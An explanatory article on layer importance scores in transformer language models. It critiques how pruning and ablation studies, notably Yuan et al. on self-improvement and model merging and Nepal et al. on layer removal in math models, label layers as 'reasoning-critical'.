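# Layer importance scores and the undefined term "reasoning-critical layer" in language models

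## What a layer importance score is and why it gives only a ranking

A layer importance score is a number representing how much one layer of a language model contributes to the model's performance on a chosen set of examples. Engineers use these scores for pruning, which means deleting layers to make a model smaller and faster. Researchers use them to study where in a network a skill is located. When the examples are mathematics problems, some of these researchers call the highest-scoring layers "reasoning-critical" and the lowest-scoring ones "reasoning-trivial", as *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. The scores only rank the layers within one model, although the labels sound absolute.

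### How a hidden state passes through the layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. Meta's open model Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the larger Llama 2 70B has 80. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the hidden state for the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

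Each layer adds its result to the hidden state and leaves what was there in place. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write hₗ for the state that enters layer l, aₗ for the output of the attention part and mₗ for the output of the MLP. The state that leaves the layer is then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass information to one another only through this stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

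The addition is why a model can run with a layer missing. If aₗ and mₗ are set to zero, the equation becomes hₗ₊₁ = hₗ, so the next layer receives the state unchanged. Without this bypass, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) note in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removing a layer would cut the flow of information and probably break the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 result in which image networks with a bypass still worked after layers were removed, while those without one did not, and then repeats the test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

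Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found much the same in the GPT-2 and Pythia model families. Deleting a layer or swapping two adjacent layers preserved 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy, except at the first layer, where accuracy again collapsed. They suspect that the residual stream lets training produce something like an ensemble of shallower networks, so that no single path through the model is indispensable.

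The middle layers do not all do the same job, even where the model tolerates losing some of them. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B still worked when they skipped a few of its middle layers. When they instead replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre one, performance collapsed faster than when they skipped them.

Tests like this, which switch off or replace a component's contribution to see what the model loses, are called ablations. One can set the contribution to zero, as above. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) replaces it with its average over many examples, which keeps the numbers in the range that later layers normally receive. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) adds random noise.

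The choice matters because an ablation can do damage of its own. In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the hidden state before and after each layer in two Llama models and found that every layer enlarges it, in one early layer by more than 70 percent. Deleting a layer therefore leaves the next one with a state that is too small. Deleting five layers of LLaMA-3-8B raised average perplexity on three collections of text from 8.5 to 28.7. Rescaling the state to close the gap, and re-scoring the remaining layers after each deletion, brought it down to 14.6. So part of the damage measured in an ablation may come from a mismatch of scale rather than lost reasoning.

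### Three families of score

Chen and colleagues group the main pruning scores by whether they are based on gradients, the performance lost when a layer is removed, or the similarity between a layer's input and output.

A gradient-based score estimates a layer's effect without removing the layer. The researcher runs the model on an example, computes the loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right tokens) and works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Large gradients throughout a layer mean that the loss is sensitive to that layer's weights. Some versions multiply each gradient by the weight itself, which approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The method takes little compute. *GradMAP* (2026), a pruning method of this kind, gets gradients for all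 the layers from one forward and one backward pass per example. But the estimate can be badly off, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and deleting a whole layer is a large one.

Removal-based scores come from ablation. The researcher removes one layer, reruns the test, records the loss in performance, and restores the layer before moving on to the next. A 32-layer model needs 33 runs, including one with nothing removed. The recorded loss may be in accuracy, perplexity or the probability of particular tokens. The scoring target is the set of tokens or answers used to measure that loss. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue that the drop in accuracy is the right measure for anyone who wants to understand a model, despite the computation it requires. However, this measure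 tests each layer with all the others still present, and a layer with a low score may become much more important once its neighbour is removed. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and found that, outside a few very sensitive places, removing two nearby groups of layers together reduces performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses.

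Scores in the remaining family compare the hidden state that enters a layer with the one that leaves it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two states. A layer that hardly turns the state gets a low score. The reasoning is that removing a layer whose output equals its input would have no effect. Computing these scores takes a single pass through the model and requires no correct answers. However, each layer adds to the state it receives, which makes neighbouring states look alike whatever the layers do. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything before it. The second layer then turns the state by 45 degrees and the thirty-first by only about 10, even though both add the same amount.

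Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make the same point about the whole stack of layers. Their "effective depth" condenses the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, which equals the number of layers if their states are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A 32-layer model reaches only about 1.9 even when its layers' updates are as different from one another as possible. Fifteen of the sixteen real models they measured scored below this benchmark, largely because their layers' updates are correlated. They explicitly say that they do not take the low values as evidence that models leave layers unused.

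Every one of these scores depends on the calibration set, the examples used to compute it, so a layer's importance is defined only for a particular dataset. The calibration set is often small. Su and colleagues choose layers using 16 passages of 256 tokens each from Wikipedia articles, and Mishra uses 128 mathematics problems that the model has already solved. A different set can give a very different score. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 from the open model OLMo, accuracy fell by about 41 percent on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, but by only about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset.

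### What GSM8K and MATH test

Studies that make claims about reasoning nearly always use one of two datasets, GSM8K or MATH. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. A typical one might be "A shop sells 12 pens at 3 dollars each and half as many notebooks at 5 dollars each. How much money does it take in?" The solver has to halve 12, multiply twice and add to get 66. MATH contains harder problems in the style of high-school competitions, graded into five difficulty levels, and many studies use a 500-problem sample called MATH500. GSM8K is no longer a demanding test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 91 percent of the GSM8K problems Mishra gave it before any pruning.

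Several studies equate performance on math problems with reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) looks for a distinct "reasoning layer" by removing layers and measuring accuracy on GSM8K. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) locates "reasoning functionality" with GSM8K and MATH500, although it studies models that work with images.

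Accuracy on such problems usually depends on the final answer alone. To get the 66, a model has to parse the sentence, keep track of which number belongs to which object, do the arithmetic, and write the result where the marking program can find it. A layer that matters for any of these tasks will score high. Sun and colleagues found that skipping or rearranging layers reduced accuracy more steeply on GSM8K than on most of their other tests, and suggested that step-by-step problems depend more on the order in which layers run. That may be right, but in one example they give, the error looks like a simple arithmetic mistake, and a damaged model has more chances to make mistakes in a long solution. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each of five steps right, it has only a 59 percent chance of getting them all right.

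### What a ranking leaves out

In a hypothetical example, someone removes the layers of two four-layer models one at a time and records how many points of accuracy each model loses on GSM8K.

| Layer removed | Model A loses | Model B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 10 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 3 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 4 points | 60 points |

The two rankings are identical. If "critical" means the top quarter of the layers, then layer 4 is critical in both models, although removing it barely affects A and severely damages B. If "critical" means a loss of at least 15 points, A has no critical layer and B has three. Both definitions are valid, but the top-quarter rule is relative, so it always labels some layer critical, even in a model where all the differences are noise. The threshold is more informative because a model can have no layers that meet it, but someone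 has to choose its value. At 25 points B would have two critical layers, and at 50 only one.

The order may be enough for pruning, because an engineer who must delete one layer needs to know only which to delete first. *BUDDY* (2026), a method for skipping layers while a model runs, deliberately discards the spacing between scores by applying rank normalisation to removal, gradient and similarity scores alike. A and B would look the same afterwards. But describing the top-ranked layers as the place where reasoning happens requires a criterion for "critical" and another for "reasoning", which a ranking does not provide.

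Authors tend to define "critical" with an adjective rather than a criterion. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, define critical layers as those whose removal leads to a "substantial performance drop". *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* likewise infers a critical role in reasoning from a "substantial" rise in errors, and *When Shallow Wins* describes layers with high scores as essential. Few readers will dispute that a drop of 80 percent, which Nepal and colleagues find in places, is substantial, but the word is of little help in deciding whether a layer is critical when removing it lowers performance by 12 percent.

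A numerical cutoff can define which layers are critical. Su and colleagues count a group of two layers as critical if removing it alone more than doubles the model's perplexity. By that rule, 4 of 14 groups are critical in Qwen3-1.7B, 5 of 17 in Gemma-3-4B, 3 of 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 of 20 in Qwen3-14B, and these are usually the earliest groups. The factor of two is a convention, but the number of critical groups depends on the model instead of being fixed in advance. The rule doesn't show which layers matter for reasoning, though, because the perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

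The word "reasoning" needs its own criterion, and researchers disagree about which tests count as reasoning tests. Hinostroza and colleagues include HellaSwag, a commonsense test, among their reasoning tasks, while Sun and colleagues use it as an example of a "semantic" task, in contrast to reasoning. Even if researchers agreed on the tests, they would still need to determine whether a layer matters for reasoning beyond its importance for everything else. For example, Lad and colleagues found that removing the first layer wrecks the prediction of ordinary text, so this layer can rank near the top on GSM8K without having any special connection to mathematics.

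Checking whether a layer is specific to reasoning requires a control task, which is a task that involves no reasoning and is scored in the same way. Suppose that removing layer 4 of model B lowers the score by 60 points on both GSM8K and a quiz of simple facts. The layer is critical by any reasonable threshold, but these results give no reason to call it a reasoning layer. Now suppose that removing layer 2 of model A lowers the GSM8K score by 2 points and leaves the quiz score unchanged. If that difference holds up when the test is repeated, there is more reason to call layer 2 a reasoning layer, but it is hardly critical.

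## The study that called early and late layers reasoning-critical

Yuan and colleagues used layer importance to explain why a popular way of training language models can reduce their accuracy. In self-improvement, a model writes several solutions to each problem in a training set, a program discards those with wrong final answers, and the model trains on the rest. Nobody has to write solutions by hand, but the gains can be narrow. After Llama 2 7B trained on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, its accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points on GSM8K but fell by 18.8 points on SAT-Math, a set of college-admission questions, and by 11.5 points on MAWPS, a collection of simple word problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 chat models, showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost accuracy on all three tests.

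Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models had partly memorised their training problems instead of learning to reason, and proposed that this happened because training had changed the wrong layers. To identify those layers, they needed to score each layer's contribution to reasoning.

### How the study defines its terms

The definition of "reasoning-critical" and "reasoning-trivial" is in an appendix to the version that appeared in the proceedings of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The earlier preprint by Yuan and colleagues used both labels without it. In the appendix they concede that they have no "rigorous theoretical definition" of either term and no earlier work to cite for them. Their definition is relative: critical layers score higher than the rest, and trivial layers lower. (The passage prints "reasoning-trivial" for both, an obvious slip.)

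They defend this as sufficient because the study only needs to compare two orderings of the layers, one by importance and one by how much training changed them. They are right about that comparison, since anyone can check whether the high scorers changed less than the low scorers without deciding how high a layer must score to count as critical. But their explanation is that training the middle layers leads to memorising and training the outer ones leads to reasoning. This requires the outer layers to have some role in reasoning that the middle layers lack, and a ranking doesn't establish that. They also don't say where "early" stops and "middle" starts, so a reader could not list the reasoning-critical layers of any model they studied.

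A neighbouring appendix addresses why the study uses this importance score. It describes the score's formula as a direct measure of how far a layer's parameters moved between the start and end of training, but the study's other formula, for weight change, is the one that measures this. The passage gives a reasonable argument for the weight-change formula but does not justify the importance score.

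### From one weight to a whole layer

The score starts from a sensible idea: a weight matters if the loss changes a lot when someone sets that weight to zero. Write L(w) for the loss on a chosen dataset with the weight at its trained value w, and L(0) for the loss with the weight removed. The importance of the weight is

|L(w) − L(0)|

The absolute value bars mean that only the size of the change counts, so a weight whose removal would lower the loss scores as high as one whose removal would raise it by the same amount.

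Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every one of a model's billion or more weights. Yuan and colleagues therefore follow Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, and use a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight and h is the curvature, meaning how fast that gradient itself changes, then

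L(w) − L(0) ≈ g·w − ½·h·w²

plus terms in w³ and beyond. Curvature is expensive to compute in a large model, so Ma and colleagues approximate it from the squared gradients of single examples. Yuan and colleagues write out the same approximation and then drop the curvature term altogether, which leaves |g·w|. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.03 gets 0.006. The score of layer n is the sum of these numbers over every weight in its attention and MLP matrices:

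Iₙ = Σ |g·w|

Dropping the curvature can miss the whole effect of removing a weight. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² for a single weight w, and training has brought w to 1, where the loss is lowest. The slope there is zero, so the weight scores 0, but removing it raises the loss from 0 to 1. Older pruning methods therefore kept the curvature and dropped the gradient term, since a finished training run should have brought the gradient close to zero. Ma and colleagues argue that the gradient is informative when the calibration set comes from outside the model's training data, because the gradient is not close to zero there. Their calibration set was ten short passages from BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books.

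### Why the sum is not the cost of removing a layer

Suppose that one weight in a layer has g·w = +0.5 and another has g·w = −0.5. To first order (using only the slopes), removing either weight changes the loss by 0.5, and removing both changes it by zero. The layer score adds absolute values, so these weights contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 even though their effects cancel. The score is therefore an upper limit on the first-order effect of removing the layer. Two layers could have the same score even if the effect of removing one is near that limit and the effect of removing the other is near zero.

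Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) compared the two options for image networks. One adds up the signed products for a group of weights and squares the total, which gives zero in the example above. The other squares each product before adding, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. They found that the signed version correlated very weakly with the true effect of removing a large group, because gradients average out towards zero once training has converged. A layer of a language model is a very large group, with tens of millions of weights. The approximation can be good for small pieces of a network. Their scores for single filters, the small pattern detectors in an image network, had a correlation above 0.93 with a reliable estimate of the filters' true importance.

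The sum also counts some contributions more than once, since the weights in a layer work in sequence. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 6, and the loss has a slope of 0.1 with respect to that output. The first weight has a gradient of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so its g·w is 0.6. The second has a gradient of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so its g·w is also 0.6. The layer score is therefore 1.2, but removing the whole chain changes the loss by only about 0.6. Ma and colleagues tried four ways of combining scores, including one that addresses this by counting only the last component in a chain, because deleting that component already erases everything computed before it. They chose plain summation because it gave much better text than the last-component rule, though its accuracy on multiple-choice tests was slightly worse.

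They also tested these scores for pruning, and the results depended heavily on the model. When they removed 20 percent of LLaMA-7B using summed |g·w| values, accuracy averaged 56.7 percent over seven commonsense and reading tests, compared with 52.7 percent for random removal. When they removed 10 percent of ChatGLM-6B, a bilingual model, the average was 36.5 percent with the |g·w| score and 45.2 percent with random removal. These tests removed attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) and MLP neurons, not whole layers. The score still needs checking on each new model, because it did worse than random removal on one of the models it was designed for.

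In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked their 20 attention heads and MLPs by gradient size and again by the accuracy lost when each was ablated. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting run. Ye calls this disagreement the gradient-causal gap. In the sorting models, gradients overrated heads in the second layer and underrated heads in the last.

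Redundancy seems to be part of the reason. Ablating one of the overrated components in a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Each had a large gradient, but the model could do without it as long as the others remained. These are four-layer models, and Ye used gradient size without multiplying by the weight, so the numbers do not apply directly to the score that Yuan and colleagues used. The warning does apply to larger models. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which covers models up to Llama-3.1-8B, describes gradient-based scores as a sometimes unreliable approximation of the results of direct intervention.

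Better estimates of each part's effect would not be enough. Mishra ablated neurons one by one and then in groups of 100, and in 90 percent of the groups, the sum of the separate effects had the opposite sign from the group's effect. Mishra attributes this partly to the effect of a single neuron being too small to measure. Removing a layer, as Nepal and colleagues did, shows what it contributes without these approximations.

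### The curves for MATH and BookCorpus

Yuan and colleagues applied the score to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a 28-layer model with extra training in mathematics. On MATH, the early and late layers scored higher than the middle ones. On BookCorpus, their example of a task without reasoning, the middle layers scored higher. They concluded from this that the early and late layers have a specialised function in reasoning. The early and late layers also scored high in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, both on MATH and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model or dataset.

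The heights of the curves are harder to interpret than their shapes. The table gives the lowest and highest values marked on each chart's vertical axis, which only roughly indicate the lowest and highest scores.

| Model | Dataset | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | MATH | 500 | 2,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | BookCorpus | 140 | 240 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 2,500 | 5,000 |
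| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Every "trivial" layer on MATH scores higher than every "important" layer on BookCorpus, typically by a factor of two or more, unless the MATH curve for the mathematics model dips far below its lowest mark. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the middle layers matter more for mathematics than for ordinary prose. The study nevertheless calls them trivial for mathematics and important for prose, and both labels are correct under the relative definition.

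The heights of the scores can't be taken at face value either, because they depend on things that have nothing to do with what a layer does. For instance, if the gradients from different examples point in random directions, averaging over 100 times as many examples makes the average gradient about ten times smaller, and the layer scores shrink with it. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many problems or passages they used, or which tokens of a MATH problem the loss covered. Readers can still compare each layer's share of the total across datasets, and the contrast in shape holds on that basis. However, the contrast is between mathematical text and books, which differ in notation and vocabulary as well as in how much reasoning they require.

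If Yuan and colleagues scored both models in the two MATH rows in the same way, then extra training in mathematics lowered the "reasoning importance" of most layers, even though it made the model better at mathematics. This is odd if the score measures how much reasoning a layer does, but expected if it reflects a gradient, which shrinks as the model fits the text. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists exam questions and mathematical web pages among the training material for the Qwen mathematics models. MATH is therefore close to what Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math trained on, and Ma and colleagues' argument for trusting the gradient term is weakest in that case.

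Ma and colleagues pruned parts of one layer at a time in LLaMA-7B and found that the first and last layers were the most sensitive, even though they used no mathematics data. This suggests that the outer layers may matter for ordinary text too, which also makes their link to reasoning less secure. The method and model were different, so the result does not contradict the BookCorpus curve.

### Did training change the wrong layers?

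With the scores in hand, Yuan and colleagues measured how far training had moved each layer. For every weight matrix in a layer they took the difference between its values before and after training, computed the size of that difference, and added up the sizes:

ΔWₙ = Σ ‖W before − W after‖

Self-improvement on MATH changed the middle layers most, while the training that turned Qwen2.5-1.5B into Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math changed the early and late layers most. The argument is that the mathematics model, which reasons well in general, changed mainly in its reasoning-critical layers, whereas the self-improved model, which generalises badly, changed mainly in its reasoning-trivial layers. The conclusion is that the self-improved model must also have been memorising, because a model that was only learning to reason would have changed mainly in the early and late layers.

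The differences behind this argument are small. The marks on the weight-change axis run from 3.2 to 3.8 for self-improvement, so the layers that changed most changed only about a fifth more than those that changed least. If a 24-layer model had eight middle layers at 3.8 and sixteen outer layers at 3.2, the middle third would receive 37 percent of the total change, compared with 33 percent under an even split. The abstract describes the updates as "concentrated" in the less critical layers, which is a strong word for a gap of that size.

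For the mathematics model the marks run from 620 to 720, so its layers also differ from one another by less than a fifth. But even its least-changed layers, in the middle, changed roughly 160 times as much as the most-changed layers in self-improvement. Because every layer changed so much more, including the "trivial" ones, it's hard to attribute the mathematics model's better reasoning to where its weights changed.

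The two training runs differ in other ways too. Yuan and colleagues describe the larger one as post-training on real data with 700 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues report that the 700-billion-token corpus belonged to the previous generation, Qwen2-Math, and already included text written by Qwen2 models. Qwen2.5-Math trained on more than a trillion tokens, including further mathematical text written by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, an approach their report's subtitle calls self-improvement. So the comparison is not between human-written and model-written data, although the mathematics model did learn from a larger related model's output and not from its own.

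One of the appendices has a better comparison, in which Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the 7,500 MATH training problems with the dataset's original solutions. The middle layers again changed most. The early and late layers changed more than they had with self-generated solutions, and Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that self-improvement holds back the critical layers. They may be right, but the middle layers changed most with both kinds of data, so this pattern looks like a feature of small-scale fine-tuning in general.

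The self-improvement curve may also describe a different model from the one named in its caption. The caption names Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The marks on the curve's layer axis come every five layers and stop at 20, while those on the importance charts go on to 25. That would fit the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B better. If the curve comes from the smaller model, the mismatch is between layer importance in one model and weight changes in another.

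Yuan and colleagues cite three studies of fine-tuning in BERT, an older language model, to explain why early and late layers would change little. Two of the studies support the claim about early layers but go against the claim about late ones. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mainly affects the top (late) layers. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that the lower layers change little compared with the higher ones, though even the higher layers keep much of their original structure.

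The study's claim that the middle layers hold only weak, implicit reasoning has a similar problem. For this claim, the study cites *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which examined questions that take more than one step to answer. In that paper, intermediate results appeared in the middle layers before the final answer emerged, and intervening on those results indicated that they help cause the answer. If so, the middle layers do a necessary part of the reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with calling them trivial.

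Yuan and colleagues do not maintain the distinction consistently either. In the introduction, they say that reasoning-critical layers receive "minimal updates" during self-improvement. Later, when they explain why their remedy should work, they say the same layers undergo "significant changes", which they take as a sign that these layers are memorising the training data. They then mention a "blurred boundary" between critical and trivial layers and suggest that the late layers are partially involved in reasoning. With weight changes between 3.2 and 3.8, either description can seem fair. But they attribute the models' failure to training having missed the critical layers, which cannot be the reason if those layers changed a lot and memorised the data.

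### Merging the models, with and without the scores

The remedy is to average the trained model with the original. In iterative model merging, Yuan and colleagues fine-tune a model on its own solutions, merge the result with the base model, and use the merged model to start the next round. In the first round, the merge is

merged = α × base + (1 − α) × fine-tuned

with α set to 0.5, so each weight ends up about halfway between its old and new values. Before merging, they also discard a random share of the weight changes and scale up the rest to compensate. (In their table of results for different values of α, a low α gives scores close to the base model's, so there α must multiply the fine-tuned weights instead. At 0.5 it makes no difference.)

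Merging often improves accuracy. After one round, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 69.3 percent on GSM8K with merging, compared with 58.5 with fine-tuning alone, and 68.8 percent on SAT-Math, compared with 50.0. But merging can also lower accuracy sharply. When the same model learned from solutions by the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its MAWPS accuracy fell from 90.0 to 72.8 percent after fine-tuning and then to 24.5 after merging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small models may have too little spare capacity to merge safely, and that MAWPS may differ from the other datasets.

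The study presents merging as a way to fix the mismatch between layers while keeping the reasoning-critical layers stable. However, the formula uses the same α for every layer. On average, it halves the change in each one, so a layer that moved a fifth further than another before the merge has still moved a fifth further afterwards. The good results show that pulling a fine-tuned model back towards its starting point can help, but they would be the same whether or not the layers had the roles the study gives them.

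An appendix reports that in later rounds of merging, the early and late layers account for more of the change than the middle layers do. Yuan and colleagues take change in these critical layers as evidence that the model is learning to reason in general. They had earlier taken change in the same layers as evidence of memorising, and they give no test that would distinguish the two.

They did try one method that uses the importance scores. It multiplies the change in each layer by that layer's score divided by the average score, so a layer with twice the average importance keeps twice as much of its change. If self-improvement neglects the critical layers, this should help. The appendix compares the two methods on a model that it does not name (accuracy in percent):

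| Method | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every layer | 44.2 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 3.4 |
| Weighted by importance | 44.2 | 27.5 | 49.3 | 2.1 |

The weighted version did no better on the two datasets used for training and worse on the two that test generalisation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, because the scores come from the training datasets, weighting by them may fit the model more closely to those datasets. They also suggest that merging layers to different degrees may make the layers work together less well, since each depends on the others' output.

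If the first reason is correct, a layer's score on MATH reflects what is particular to that dataset. A high score then shows that the layer matters for MATH, and "reasoning-critical" is too broad a label.

The second may simply come from the formula. With α at 0.5, a layer that scores more than twice the average moves past its fine-tuned values to values that no training run reached. Some layers could well have done this on the MATH curve for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, where the highest score is five times the lowest. So the poor result might come from overshooting, even if the ranking is sound.

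The result is also weak. Many of the study's SAT-Math scores, such as 18.8, 28.1 and 87.5, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test had 32 questions. The 6.9-point gap would then be about two questions. On MAWPS, both versions barely worked.

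## Removing one layer at a time in eight math models

Nepal and colleagues wanted to know whether further training makes a model better at mathematics by building new mechanisms or by making better use of existing ones. To find out, they switched off one layer at a time and counted how many problems the model could still solve.

The experiments used four versions each of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. The base version had only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other three versions each added a form of post-training: instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests; distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's output; or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers.

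The models answered 1,000 GSM8K problems, the 500 MATH500 problems and, as a control task, 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, such as "How old was Jimi Hendrix when he died?" Removing one layer at a time from four 28-layer models and four 32-layer models produced 240 altered models, which gave about 600,000 answers in all.

### What zeroing a layer does

Zeroing a layer means setting its weights to 0, so that both of its parts add nothing to the hidden state, which passes through unchanged.

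The formula that Nepal and colleagues give for the output of a zeroed layer doesn't match this. In their version, the surviving state goes through a layer normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size. That would be right for the original transformer design, which normalises the state after each addition. Llama and Qwen instead normalise at the entrance to each part, and only the copy that the part reads:

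u = h + Attention(Norm(h))

next state = u + MLP(Norm(u))

When both parts return zero, u equals h and the next state equals u, so no normalisation touches the state that passes through.

The formula is probably an error in the write-up, because zeroing the weights in a standard implementation of either model leaves the state unchanged. If the code had followed the formula, the experiment would have disrupted the model much more. For example, if the state has length 100 and the next layer adds a vector of length 5, the correction is small. If normalisation had first cut the state to length 10, the same vector would be half as long as the state, and some of the lost accuracy would come from that change of scale.

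*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, which borrows the method, supports this reading. Its main text describes skipping a layer by using the layer's input as its output. Its appendix describes setting all the attention and MLP weights to zero, and notes that this reduces the layer to an identity transformation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) writes the skip as hₗ₊₁ = hₗ, the same equation that zeroing produces. In models built like these, zeroing a layer's weights has the same effect as skipping the layer.

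### The layers that stood out

Removing layer 23 did the most damage in Qwen, and removing layer 15 or 18 did the most in Llama. Removing any one of these layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent in mathematics and by 10 to 30 percent on TriviaQA. The same layers stood out in all four versions of each model, at every MATH difficulty level, and in all seven MATH subjects. Llama's two layers are also in the middle of the network, where the reasoning-trivial layers would be according to Yuan and colleagues.

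Drops of this size are far too large to be sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy figure is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 problems and 2.2 with 500.

An independent researcher's blog post, *When Less is More* (2026), repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with a different prompt and only 100 GSM8K problems per layer. Some of its results are below, with layers numbered from 0. The intact model had a perplexity of 15.3.

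| Layer removed | GSM8K accuracy (percent) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 10,183 |
| 1 | 0 | 19,103 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 59 | 2.0 |
| 31 | 2 | 44.7 |

Removing layer 15 or layer 18 again did severe damage, which is good evidence that the Llama result is real. But removing layer 13 did just as much, and 100 problems are too few to rank the three. The apparent gain from removing layer 28 is also uncertain, since the blog's 95 percent interval runs from a 3-point loss to a 25-point gain.

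The pattern is less clear in Mistral-7B, the other model in the blog post. Apart from layers 0 and 1, removing layer 17 did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 37 to 13 percent. Removing any one of three other layers brought accuracy within 6 points of that. So perhaps only some model families have a few standout layers. Nepal and colleagues list testing only two families, both at 7 to 8 billion parameters, as one of their limitations.

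They also removed attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. Both contributed to the damage at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. At Llama's layer 18, removing attention had almost no effect, while removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer, so that layer's importance comes almost entirely from its MLP.

### Does post-training leave the critical layers alone?

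Nepal and colleagues conclude that the important layers form during pre-training and that post-training does not create new ones. The second claim is well supported at the level of whole layers, because the peaks stayed in place even though the prompts differed between versions. For example, the base Llama got a bare question and the words "Let's think step by step", while the instruction-tuned one got a system message asking for a boxed answer.

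The claim that layer importance forms during pre-training is an inference. All the base models had finished pre-training, so the experiment can show that the layers were important by the end of it, but not when or how they became important. If post-training changed the weights only slightly, it's not very surprising that the peaks stayed at the same layers. We can't tell from Nepal and colleagues' accuracy figures whether post-training left a layer alone or changed it substantially while it remained important.

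Other work suggests that the structure is not completely fixed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports that distillation spreads reasoning ability more evenly across layers and makes a model more robust to losing one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads for reasoning that emerge during post-training. Both findings could be compatible with stable peaks, since the most important layer can stay the same while the gap between it and the others shrinks, and new heads can appear in a layer that was already important. But the word "invariant" in the paper's title is too strong for a result about which layers rank highest. Removing one layer at a time would also miss any newly important layers that can compensate for each other's removal.

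### Which layers count as critical?

Removing the earliest layers also destroys accuracy in mathematics. Nepal and colleagues treat these layers separately because a model without them stops producing coherent text, so its failure is little evidence about mathematics in particular. Consistent with this explanation, removing only the MLP from layer 1 in Qwen or layer 2 in Llama caused complete failure, which they attribute to the MLP's role in the early processing of meaning.

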